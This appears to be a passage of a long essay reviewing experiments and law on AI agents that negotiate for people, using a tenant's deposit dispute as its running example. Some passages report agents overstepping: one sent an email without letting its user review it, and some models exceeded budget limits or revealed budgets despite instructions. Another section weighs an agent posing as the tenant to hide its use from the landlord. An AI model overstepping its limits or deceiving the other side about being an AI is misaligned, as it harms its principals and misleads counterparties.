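So an AI representative can give people real process control, meaning influence over what it says for them. But people may not feel they had that influence. Imas's results concern prices and don't measure this feeling, and a tenant who sees only the final figure can't tell which of her instructions affected it. The results also suggest that some people would benefit much more than others from this kind of participation. Someone who writes poor instructions may have every opportunity to state her case and still get a bad deal.

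### When the ratings come from machines

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment than Project Deal that also measured subjective value. In a competition, 278 people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then conducted 180,098 negotiations with each other over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job offer. After a negotiation, the AI agent on the other side completed the Subjective Value Inventory. Its answers represented how the counterpart would feel, so they don't directly measure whether the person who wrote the instructions would accept the deal.

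Vaccaro and colleagues compared such AI ratings with human ones and found a correlation of 0.58. This is fairly strong, but one set of ratings still accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. AI ratings may therefore be useful for comparing thousands of agents, but they are a poor guide to how a particular person would feel.

Agents instructed to be warm and sympathetic received higher subjective value ratings and reached more deals. They also earned more overall, because an agent that fails to reach a deal gets little or nothing. But among completed deals that involved several issues, warm agents earned fewer points and agents instructed to be assertive earned more. One agent in the competition was instructed to win by "ruthless tactics", and other agents often walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

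Comparing only the settlements that previous users obtained could mislead a principal who is choosing an agent. The assertive agent would look better because the comparison would leave out its failed negotiations. The principal might then be dissatisfied with a warm agent even though it had given her a better chance of getting any money.

### Regret and ownership

The closest research on regret concerns everyday tasks, not bargaining. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages, to do five tasks, including finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers, and writing and sending an email to a professor.

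Students were by far the most concerned about the email. They rated how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting, and the average was 4.65 out of 5 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, although the task was to draft and send it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still expected a chance to review it first.

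Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*. In their account, people can think an agent did a task well and still wish it had asked their permission first. If this extends to bargaining, the tenant might think 520 pounds is a good result and still be unhappy that the agent said yes for her. Accepting the landlord's offer resembles sending an email to a professor, because somebody else sees it and she can't easily take it back.

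But the study is weaker evidence of regret than the name suggests. The researchers asked students to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invited complaints, and then inferred regret from the answers. Students also gave the email the lowest rating for success (3.70 out of 5, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so some of them may simply have disliked what the agent wrote. Nobody in the study used a human assistant, and a student might have been just as alarmed if a friend had emailed the professor without showing her the draft.

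Delegation regret also makes a narrower claim than the four-premise argument. The students were happy to let the agent do most of the work and objected mainly to losing the final decision. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, they missed decision control far more than process control. If tenants feel the same way, an agent that asks before accepting a deal would remove most of the objection, even if it handled all the negotiation.

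A person can approve a deal her agent made and still not feel that it is hers. In an experiment described in *ChatGPT, what am I missing? (2026)*, people who had prepared for a negotiation with AI rated whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for its content and whether it reflected their own reasoning. Researchers could ask the same questions of people whose agents had made a deal. The answers could matter in practice, since McEwen and Maiman thought that defendants paid more reliably after mediation partly because they felt responsible for what they had agreed to. A landlord whose agent promised 520 pounds may feel less bound by the promise than if he had made it himself.

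There seems to be no experiment on whom people blame when their AI agent gets them a bad deal. A tenant could blame the agent, the company that made it, the landlord, or herself for giving poor instructions. Imas's findings suggest that blaming herself would sometimes be reasonable. But if she does, she may not contest a deal that she would have contested if a solicitor had negotiated it, and a survey might then record her as having accepted it.

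### The missing comparison

A direct test of the argument would give people the same deal and vary only who had bargained for it. No published experiment appears to have done this with AI representatives. Latour's experiment varied how lawyers represented people in court, and Chugunova and Luhan's varied whether a human or an algorithm divided people's money, but neither involved an AI representing one side.

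One recent experiment shows that involving AI in a negotiation need not make people less satisfied. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), people in the group with a language model as an "information fiduciary" were 0.74 points more satisfied with their final agreement, on a seven-point scale, than people in the control group. They also thought the agreement fairer and were more satisfied with the process. But the agreements could differ between the groups, so people may have liked the process better because it led to better terms. The analysis also included only people who reached an agreement, which would distort the comparison if the AI affected which negotiations succeeded.

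Researchers could hold the deal constant by using a scripted landlord who always ends up offering 520 pounds. One group of tenants would bargain with him themselves, another would send a human representative, and a third an AI. Comparing the first two groups would show how much people mind being absent, and comparing the last two would show how much they mind being represented by a machine. After rating the deal, each tenant would decide whether to take the money or go to an adjudicator, so the researchers could observe acceptance as well as ask about it.

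Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Satisfaction ratings in the fiduciary experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If replacing a human representative with an AI lowered satisfaction by a quarter of a point, about the difference Chugunova and Luhan found between human and algorithmic decisions, researchers would need some 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A half-point drop would require only about 180. If an experiment with 50 tenants per group found no difference, that would be very weak evidence that none exists.

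### Satisfied, or unable to tell?

Suppose a tenant is content with the 520 pounds her agent got. She may accept the deal because the agent raised her points, the landlord answered them, and his answers made the result seem fair to her. Or she may accept it because the figure sounds reasonable and she doesn't know that a better agent would have got more. She would give the same high rating in a survey either way, but the first premise describes only the former.

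People who bargain for themselves also have trouble judging their deals. Curhan and colleagues point out that negotiators rarely learn the best deal the other side would have accepted, so their feeling of success is often the only feedback they get. But a tenant who haggles in person at least hears how firmly the landlord refuses to go higher. If she delegates and receives only a figure, she loses this clue. A transcript would restore some of it if she reads it and the agent bargained well enough for the landlord's refusals to be informative.

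Telling people what they missed is one way to distinguish the two kinds of acceptance. If the 13% price difference in Project Deal applied to the deposit, a stronger agent would have got the tenant almost 590 pounds. If she accepted 520 because she couldn't see the loss, she should become much less satisfied when she learns this. If she thinks her case received a proper hearing, she may still be disappointed, but she should be less inclined to reject the deal if the research on fair procedures is right. Anthropic surveyed its staff before telling them which models had represented them, so their ratings don't show how they would have reacted to the news.

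Unnoticed losses also pose a problem for the case for delegation, because people who can't tell when an agent has done worse for them probably can't tell when it has done better either. The fourth premise would then be true because people didn't know they had received the money, rather than because they refused to trade participation for it, which is the reason its supporters usually have in mind.

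The tenant could tell whether her deal was good or bad if she had honest figures for what similar tenants recovered through other agents and on their own. The company that supplies her agent has little reason to show her the bad deals, and it can't discover them by asking users whether they are satisfied. To find a loss like the one in Project Deal, it would need to have different models bargain over the same things, as Anthropic did.

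## Bargaining with someone else's AI agent

The landlord must also accept the deal, and he didn't choose the tenant's agent. He might refuse a figure from the agent that he would have accepted from the tenant, a failure of acceptance like the one the four-premise argument predicts. Or he might settle with the agent but offer it less than he would have offered her. Experiments so far provide more evidence of lower offers than of extra refusals.

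### What a refusal costs

Researchers often study refusals with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Someone who turns down two pounds out of ten gives up two pounds to stop the proposer getting eight. Because refusing costs money and complaining in a satisfaction survey doesn't, a refusal is stronger evidence that a person doesn't accept a result. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) explain in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* that proposers usually offer 40–50% of the money and responders usually reject offers of about 20%, even though a responder who cared only about money would take any offer above zero.

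The same researchers also used the *impunity game*, in which the proposer keeps his or her share even if the other player refuses. In one of their experiments, 198 people received offers of only two or three lottery tickets out of 20. They accepted 32% of these offers in the ultimatum game and 69% in the impunity game. So in almost a third of the impunity games, people gave up their own tickets to object, even though refusing did not reduce the proposer's share.

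### Lower offers, but few extra refusals

In another of these experiments, 197 people made the offers. Some thought they were dealing with another participant, and others with a computer agent that decided on a participant's behalf. They offered an average of 7.3 tickets to the person and 6.3 to the agent. But recipients accepted unfair offers about as often from an agent (52%) as from a human (50%), and a later experiment with 300 people found no difference either. All these averages combine the ultimatum and impunity games.

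Guilt may explain why people's offers changed but their refusals didn't. In earlier research that de Melo and colleagues describe, people felt less guilty about treating a computer unfairly than a person, but just as envious when a computer treated them unfairly. A landlord might likewise feel less guilty about making a low offer to a tenant's agent, although the tenant loses the same amount.

People treat language models similarly. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for another participant, who still received the money. People offered 4.53 units out of 10 when they knew ChatGPT would respond, and 4.81 when a person would. They also demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person before accepting an offer (4.17 compared with 4.12).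 Tailoring ChatGPT's decisions to the other participant's preferences didn't help.

Borthakur and colleagues found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans, according to a review by Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*. Erlei and colleagues found that many responders preferred a human opponent even when that cost them money. So some landlords may not want to deal with an agent, whatever it offers.

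People also apply different social standards to an AI's offers. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how appropriate it was to divide 10 pounds in various ways when the recipient could not refuse. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so their ratings show what they thought others would approve of. They rated an equal split the most appropriate whoever chose it, but leaving the decision to an AI lowered that split's rating by about 0.2 points on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the outcome was the same.

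In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, they thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from an AI than from a human, but the difference was clear only when the AI offered the responder more than half. Perhaps people feel rude refusing a generous person but worry less about offending a machine. A landlord who would be embarrassed to refuse a tenant's reasonable offer might feel comfortable refusing it from her agent. Participants also considered it no less appropriate for an AI to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so, so the tenant's agent could turn down a bad offer without seeming any ruder than she would.

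### Deciding in advance

People also behave differently when an agent acts for them. In the experiment on offers, people who programmed an agent to make their offer gave an average of 7.2 tickets, compared with 6.4 for people who made the offer themselves. People who programmed an agent to respond were less willing to accept unfair offers. The last row of the table comes from *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2017), by the same researchers.

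| Participants | Accepted directly | Accepted through a programmed agent | Accepted in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 62% | 39% | – |
| 300 | 60% | 45% | 46% (decided in advance, without an agent) |
| 145 | 53% | 37% | 38% (instructed a human representative) |

The last column suggests that the machine itself had little to do with the change. To program an agent, people had to say how they would answer every possible offer before they saw a real one. De Melo and colleagues think this makes people look for a rule they can apply consistently, and a norm of fairness provides one. By contrast, someone who has just been offered three tickets may think only about whether three is better than none.

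"Fairer" here means making more equal offers and rejecting unequal ones, which can lose people money. In another experiment, 96 people tried to sell mobile phones to a buyer who made barely any concessions. Of those who had programmed an agent, 23% reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly. The tenant could have the same problem if she tells her agent to accept no less than £450 and the landlord won't go above £430. She might have accepted £430 in person, but her agent would reject it unless it could ask her first.

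The agents in these experiments only carried out fixed decisions. A tenant who tells a language model to "get as much as you can" doesn't have to think about each possible offer, so delegation may not make her any fairer.

### When the AI's earnings go to a person

The landlord might be more generous if he remembered that a person would get the money. Fu and colleagues tested this with 78 participants, mostly students, at the University of Osaka. In each of ten rounds, two players bargained over 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could accept or make a counter-offer, and if they still disagreed, the first player made a final offer. At each new stage, the points fell to 60% of their previous value for the first player and 40% for the second.

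One group bargained with other people. Another bargained with an agent built on GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. A third bargained with the same agent, but the agent's points could count towards another participant's pay.

| Opponent | Average opening offer from humans | Humans accepted opening offers below 50 | Rounds without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.7 | 85.3% | 8.5% |
| AI | 38.2 | 86.0% | 1.9% |
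| AI with a human beneficiary | 38.3 | 97.6% | 0% |

The AI again received lower offers, and having a human beneficiary didn't significantly raise the average. But people were much more willing to accept the AI's offers when refusing could hurt that beneficiary. The AI nearly always opened by offering 40 points, and the second player could never earn more by refusing, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 by then. People who refused were therefore risking their own money to object.

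The third group was also paid differently. Half the time, participants' pay depended on what an AI agent in the same role had earned from somebody else, so they had less to lose by refusing an offer. That should have encouraged refusals, but it might also have made people care less about a poor offer. Each group had only 26 people, and each person answered several offers, so a few stubborn participants could account for many of the refusals.

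### The cost of an AI label

A real AI may bargain differently from a person, so it can be hard to tell whether people are reacting to how it bargains or to the fact that it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, avoided this problem by having humans make every decision, including those of players labelled "AI". They had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. Each player saw the other two labelled as "Human" or "AI" but couldn't see their own label. The researchers told some groups that the AI players were independent agents and told others that they were delegates making decisions for people.

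Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels. Players divided 12 points by choosing a split on a grid, and had no other way to communicate. A split became final once at least two players had held it for ten seconds, and anyone who hadn't joined got nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and fell steadily to zero over two minutes. One randomly selected round determined each player's bonus.

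| Result in groups with both labels | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player joined the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when the player joined | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round than those with the Human label. Worse terms accounted for 71% of the gap, and being left out of deals accounted for the other 29%. When players with a Human label faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers gave the Human 3.33 points and the AI 2.39. The earnings gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. It was 22 pence in groups with two Human labels and one AI label, and 12 pence in groups with one Human label and two AI labels.

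Players with the AI label also earned about 12 pence less in deals that all three players accepted. They may have accepted terms they thought unfair, because the other two could make a deal without them and leave them with nothing. The last player to join received about 2.6 points less than the first, but players with the label received about half a point less even after adjustment for joining order. They didn't know they had the label, so they couldn't tell that it was costing them money. A tenant who sees only the final figure may not notice such a penalty either.

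The experiment can't show why people offered less. They might have cared less about an AI's earnings, or expected it to settle for less. About 31% of the people who joined a group dropped out or were excluded from the analysis. The researchers didn't report whether this happened more often to players with one of the labels. If it did, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

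#### Does it help to be someone's delegate?

The tenant's agent would be a delegate, so the delegate version of the experiment is more relevant. The average gap was 14.8 pence with delegates and 16.0 pence with independent agents. The reduction estimated by a statistical model was 0.7 pence, which was not statistically significant. The experiment might still have missed a real effect of the description.

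The researchers therefore used an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at 7.1 pence in either direction. The plausible range for the true change ran from a 7.2-pence reduction in the gap to a 5.7-pence increase, so the reduction could be just over the limit (*p* = 0.051). Calling the AI a delegate could cut the gap by nearly half, increase it by more than a third, or have no effect.

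The result depends on how the limits are set. Godazgar and colleagues got limits of 11.8 pence when they used another measure of how much earnings varied, and the range fell well within them. But a change of 11.8 pence would remove more than three-quarters of the gap, so ruling out anything larger isn't very informative. Opening offers also showed a hint of improvement. Players with Human labels offered independent agents 0.93 points less than they offered Humans, but offered delegates only 0.68 points less. The researchers didn't test whether this difference was more than chance.

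### How large a penalty would cancel the tenant's gain?

Suppose the agent would win 520 pounds if the landlord treated it like a human negotiator. The tenant would get 400 pounds by negotiating in person, so a penalty of 120 pounds, or 23%, would cancel her gain from using the agent. The table applies the penalties from these experiments to the 520 pounds.

| Source of the estimate | Penalty | What the tenant would get |
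|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues, ultimatum offers | 6% | £490 |
| Fu and colleagues, opening offers | 8% | £476 |
| Godazgar and colleagues, earnings when included | 12% | £456 |
| De Melo and colleagues, offers in both games | 13% | £453 |
| Godazgar and colleagues, all earnings | 18% | £429 |

She still comes out ahead in every row. The 18% figure includes rounds in which the other two players made a deal without the person labelled AI. Her landlord can't settle her deposit with somebody else, so 12% is probably a better guide. These are rough estimates, since none of the experiments involved a landlord who thought his tenant had damaged the kitchen.

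A less capable agent could easily leave her worse off. With a 12% penalty, an agent would have to do about 14% better than she would in person to match her 400 pounds. An agent that could get 450 pounds from a landlord who didn't mind AI would get her only about 394 from one who did.

More refusals could also cancel the gain. If she would otherwise get 456 pounds, an extra 12% chance that the landlord refuses and she gets nothing would reduce her average to about 400 pounds. She would lose much less if she could still go to an adjudicator and get the 450 pounds that an honest bill would leave her.

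The landlord's penalty also makes the deal harder for the tenant to accept. In the invented equation used earlier, 520 pounds made up for her smaller part in the bargaining if the perceived fairness of the process was at least 0.69. At 456 pounds, perceived fairness would have to be at least about 0.75.

### Keeping the agent secret

The tenant could try to avoid the penalty by having the agent write from her email address as if it were her. With a 12% penalty, this would be worth about 64 pounds to her, so she has a reason not to tell the landlord about the agent unless the law requires it.

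In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people who couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate. Participants delegated slightly more often when the other side couldn't see it (41% compared with 38%). But people might become less generous towards everyone if they thought nearly all the messages they received came from agents.

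The researchers also asked 647 other people to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. They mostly couldn't when they saw only the decisions. When they could also read the reasons for each decision, they did better than chance in four of the five games, because ChatGPT's explanations were more technical. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and current models write much more naturally. The tenant's agent may be more likely to reveal itself by answering within seconds at three in the morning, or by not knowing details of the home that a tenant would know.

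People who hide their use of an AI agent and are found out could lose more trust than those who disclose it from the start. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann studied AI use in other settings and found that disclosing it reduced trust in the person who used it, which they attribute to a loss of perceived legitimacy. Gentler wording, such as saying that a person had reviewed the AI's work, didn't prevent this. But Schilke says in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust falls even further when somebody else exposes the AI use.

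The risk of exposure would deter the tenant less if she had a good alternative to a negotiated deal. Suppose she would get 520 pounds by successfully hiding her use of an agent and 456 by disclosing it. If the landlord would end the talks on discovering the agent, leaving her with nothing, she would get more on average by hiding it only if the chance of discovery were below about 12%. If she could still get 450 pounds from an adjudicator, that threshold would rise to about 90%. Access to an adjudicator therefore protects her from a landlord who refuses to deal with machines, but it also makes deceiving him less risky.

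If the landlord found out only after signing that he had been bargaining with a program, he might feel that he had agreed to something different. He may have conceded the oven because the program's message made him believe the tenant was upset. He could then delay payment or dispute the agreement, even if he had thought 520 pounds was reasonable when he signed. No experiment seems to have tested how people react when they discover a hidden agent after making a deal.

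Voluntary disclosure puts honest tenants at a disadvantage, because only those who disclose are penalised. In an article for The Conversation, Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can persuade people to follow a disclosure rule if organisations enforce it strictly. A landlord can do little to enforce such a rule alone, but a negotiation platform that supplied the agents could label their messages automatically. Tenants who used those agents would then no longer lose out by being honest.

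## Approval, appeal and the right to a human

A tenant who has an AI agent bargain for her gives up most of the talking but can keep the final decision. Whether that makes up for her lost voice depends on why she wanted one. If people put their case mainly to influence the result, as Thibaut and Walker thought, a veto should be an adequate replacement. On the relational account, a veto is a much weaker substitute, because the landlord still hasn't listened to her about the extractor fan.

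### Six ways to keep some control

The table runs roughly from the least control to the most.

| Control | What the tenant can do | Cost in time | Effect on bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in advance | Rule out deals below a set figure | A few minutes beforehand | A firm limit can help, but can also cause deadlock |
| Appeal to a human | Ask a person to reconsider the result | Days or weeks | The landlord may hold back in case the result changes |
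| Consultation | Answer the agent's questions during the talks | She has to be reachable | Small if she answers quickly |
| Ratification | Refuse the finished deal before it binds | One reading at the end | The agent can't promise that a deal will hold |
| Withdrawal | Cancel a deal that already binds | None unless she uses it | The landlord can't rely on the deal until the period ends |
| Adjustment | Change the terms within a set range | A few minutes at the end | The landlord has to leave room for changes |

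The order is debatable, since a veto over a terrible deal could matter more to her than the freedom to change a good one by ten pounds. An appeal ranks low because somebody else makes the new decision.

Limits are easy to set, but they only work if the agent obeys them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes simulated purchases in which weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, went over the buyer's budget in more than 10% of cases. One agent with a 500-dollar limit paid 900 dollars for a phone. Those models are now old, and a company can also enforce a limit with ordinary software that blocks any deal outside it.

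A limit can cost the user money even when the agent obeys it. In the same simulations, buyers with high budgets paid about 10% more for the same products, because their agents tended to accept as soon as an offer came within budget. Some agents also revealed the budget when the seller asked, despite instructions not to. A tenant who sets a minimum of 450 pounds could therefore end up with 450 from a landlord who would have paid 520.

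### What a veto costs

A landlord may be willing to pay for the certainty of dealing with an agent that can close on the spot. If the tenant still has to approve the deal, he may worry that she will ask for more after a figure is agreed. Suppose he would pay 520 pounds at most and expects her to ask for another 40 before she signs. He then tells her agent that he can't go above 480. If she approves 480 straight away, having the veto has cost her 40 pounds.

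A veto can also strengthen the tenant's position. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators sometimes do better when they have less freedom to concede. The tenant's agent could truthfully tell the landlord that it has no authority to accept 480 pounds and that she may well refuse. This helps only if the landlord believes she would refuse. If an adjudicator would probably give her 450, a threat to turn down 480 isn't very convincing. In this dispute, the veto mainly protects her against the agent's mistakes.

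Some invented figures show when that protection is worth having. Suppose one deal in 20 is a blunder that returns only 300 pounds, and the tenant always notices, rejects the deal and gets 450 from an adjudicator. Approval then gains her an average of 7.50 pounds per deal. Suppose also that the other deals are good offers of 520, but the landlord withdraws 5% of them while she is thinking, which leaves her with 450. She then loses an average of about 3.30 pounds per deal. Approval is worthwhile at those rates, but not if the agent blunders in fewer than about 2% of deals, or if she approves everything without reading it.

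She could avoid most of the delay by giving the agent different instructions for different offers. It could accept 500 pounds or more at once, ask her about offers from 400 to 500, and refuse anything lower. That would also prevent the deadlock in which her agent rejects an offer of 430 pounds that she would have taken.

### Slight control over a forecast

The best evidence that a little control changes people's attitudes comes from forecasting. In their 2018 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict high school students' percentile rank on a maths test. They told participants that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

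The first experiment had 288 participants. Among those who had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying entirely on their own, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

The second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could change.

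| Largest change allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Reducing the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. On average, people who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 5.0, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by only 1.3. Two percentiles is a fiftieth of the scale, which would be 18 pounds of the tenant's deposit.

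The third experiment bears more directly on acceptance, because the researchers assigned 818 people to a method and asked how they felt after using it. Those who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model again.

This wish for control doesn't seem to be specific to machines. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred using another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) puts a desire for agency first among the causes of algorithm aversion, but this evidence suggests some of that desire would remain if a human solicitor did the bargaining.

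Raising a forecast by two percentiles takes nothing from anyone, but a tenant who raises her settlement by 18 pounds takes that money from the landlord. Her agent could avoid this problem by bringing her two offers the landlord has already approved, such as 520 pounds today or 535 at the end of the month. She could then choose between them without reopening the talks. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a choice makes people more willing to accept a deal negotiated by an AI.

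### Control together with conversation

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of control in a setting where one person's gain was often another's loss. In their study, 71 people in 23 groups divided snacks and drinks to take home. A points-based algorithm like the one that divided Anna and Ben's belongings first proposed a split. The researchers then explained the algorithm and showed everyone's points. Finally, participants tried other splits and discussed as a group whether to change the result. They rated the fairness of the result after each stage.

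The explanation had mixed effects. Some people who had felt they received too little saw that others wanted the disputed items more. Others learned that one person had done much worse than the rest and thought the result less fair. Seeing the points also made people hold themselves, rather than the algorithm, responsible. One participant said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault."

After the last stage, all the groups thought the algorithm's split was fair, although only 22% of them had changed it. Seventeen people said trying alternatives had shown them the original result might be the best available. An agent could offer the tenant something similar by showing her which figures the landlord had rejected.

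But the last stage gave participants a conversation as well as control over the result, so the study can't show that control alone would have been enough. One participant complained about the calculated split, saying "I never got to tell them what I want", even though he had entered his preferences as points. The split began to feel fairer to him once the group was talking, because "there's people behind the words". For him, at least, a veto would probably not have been a substitute for being heard.

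Every group also went through the stages in the same order, and the goods cost no more than five dollars each. Even so, people in both sets of experiments valued having power over the result but seldom used it in full.

The evidence about language-model agents is thinner. In Zhu and colleagues' trading game, people preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could change over a delegate they couldn't stop, but the researchers didn't ask whether people were more willing to accept the deals they made with the adviser. Project Deal's participants were broadly satisfied even though they didn't sign off on their deals. An experiment could test whether the right to refuse a deal makes people more willing to accept it by giving everyone the same deal from the same agent and letting only half of them refuse.

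### When an agent's deal binds

The law doesn't generally require the tenant's approval before a program can commit her. Nearly every American state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one.

The Act gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's program. An American landlord who types 5,200 dollars instead of 520 can undo the error if the tenant's agent gave him no chance to correct it, he reports it promptly and he has not benefited from it. The Act has no matching rule for a tenant whose own agent makes a mistake, although she can still rely on the general law of mistake.

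In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer template, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. It makes an exception when the user couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. It has no force until a country enacts it, and countries can leave parts out.

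Neither text governs a tenancy in England, where the ordinary law of contract applies. A Singaporean case suggests how a court in a similar legal system might reason. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency exchange cancelled trades that automated software had made at about 250 times the market price. The Court of Appeal ruled against the exchange. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake, the judges asked what the programmer had known. That approach suits programs that follow fixed rules, as those did, but it would be harder to apply to a language model that chooses its own arguments.

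A right to withdraw would help the tenant, but she doesn't have one. In the United Kingdom and the EU, consumers usually have 14 days to cancel something they buy online from a business. That right doesn't cover residential lettings, and a landlord who settles a deposit dispute isn't selling the tenant anything. She may be able to cancel her subscription to the agent, but that wouldn't undo the deal it made.

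### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the organisation, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

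Even if a tenant in the EU had consented to an AI adjudicator, Article 22 of the GDPR would let her put her case to a person afterwards. The organisation using the AI could avoid Article 22 by having a human decide with the AI's help, but European data protection authorities say that the human's involvement has to be meaningful. Participants in the robot-judge experiments demanded less than the law does and were satisfied with a brief review.

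Article 22 fits her own agent less well. If she told it to accept any offer above 450 pounds, the decision is arguably hers. Even if it weren't hers, her complaint would be against the company that runs the agent, and the landlord would still have his contract.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Organisations no longer need to fit one of Article 22's exceptions to make most significant decisions automatically, but they must still let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So a British tenant has little power to stop an AI from deciding her case, but she can ask for a person to review the decision.

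### AI in courts and dispute schemes

The EU's AI Act mostly puts duties on the companies that build and use AI. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and those used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

*Recital 61*, an explanatory passage in the Act, limits this to dispute resolution whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. It also states that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". It isn't clear how far this restricts a private adjudicator, because that part of the recital refers to judges, and a recital guides interpretation but doesn't create rights by itself.

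An AI that rules on deposit disputes would probably count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes a system that drafts small-claims decisions among its examples, though it has no example specific to alternative dispute resolution. A court chatbot that only explains deadlines and available remedies is not high-risk. The tenant's bargaining agent probably isn't either, since it works for her and not for a court or a dispute scheme.

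The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems already on the market by the new date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private scheme that starts using an AI adjudicator in early 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to comply.

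### Telling the landlord that he is dealing with an AI

The EU already requires companies to disclose AI negotiators. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

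In July, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines that specifically mention agents that negotiate or conclude contracts. These agents have to disclose that they are artificial and whom they represent. The guidelines exclude exchanges between machines whose output isn't meant to reach a person, but this exclusion would rarely apply to a settlement that a landlord has to read.

The duty to disclose falls on the company that provides the agent, not on the tenant. If she properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it herself, the guidelines don't require disclosure. Merely being able to intervene isn't enough. Some tenants will therefore be able to avoid the penalty landlords seem to impose on AI negotiators, but only by doing more of the work themselves.

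The European Commission also wants agents to identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation. This includes cases where they have relied on another AI's output. A tenant about to approve a deal might learn that a machine had written the landlord's courteous replies. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently. They don't cover a purely British dispute, although a company that sells the same agent across Europe may find it simpler to label its messages everywhere.

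### Huq's case against a general right

The law professor Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no good general case for a right to have a human make state decisions, such as those about bail and welfare. In his view, concern for accuracy doesn't justify the right, because a machine may make fewer mistakes. Concern for participation and reasons doesn't justify it either, because people can have a say before a machine decides, and human officials often listen badly or hide their real reasons. A human decision also doesn't guarantee individual treatment, because humans too judge people by generalising from earlier cases. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning roughly one from a system that has met proper standards of accuracy and fairness.

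Research on forecasting partly supports him. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people who adjusted an algorithm's forecasts made them worse. If reviewers also make an AI adjudicator's rulings worse by adjusting them, a tenant who insists on a human could wait longer for a less accurate decision.

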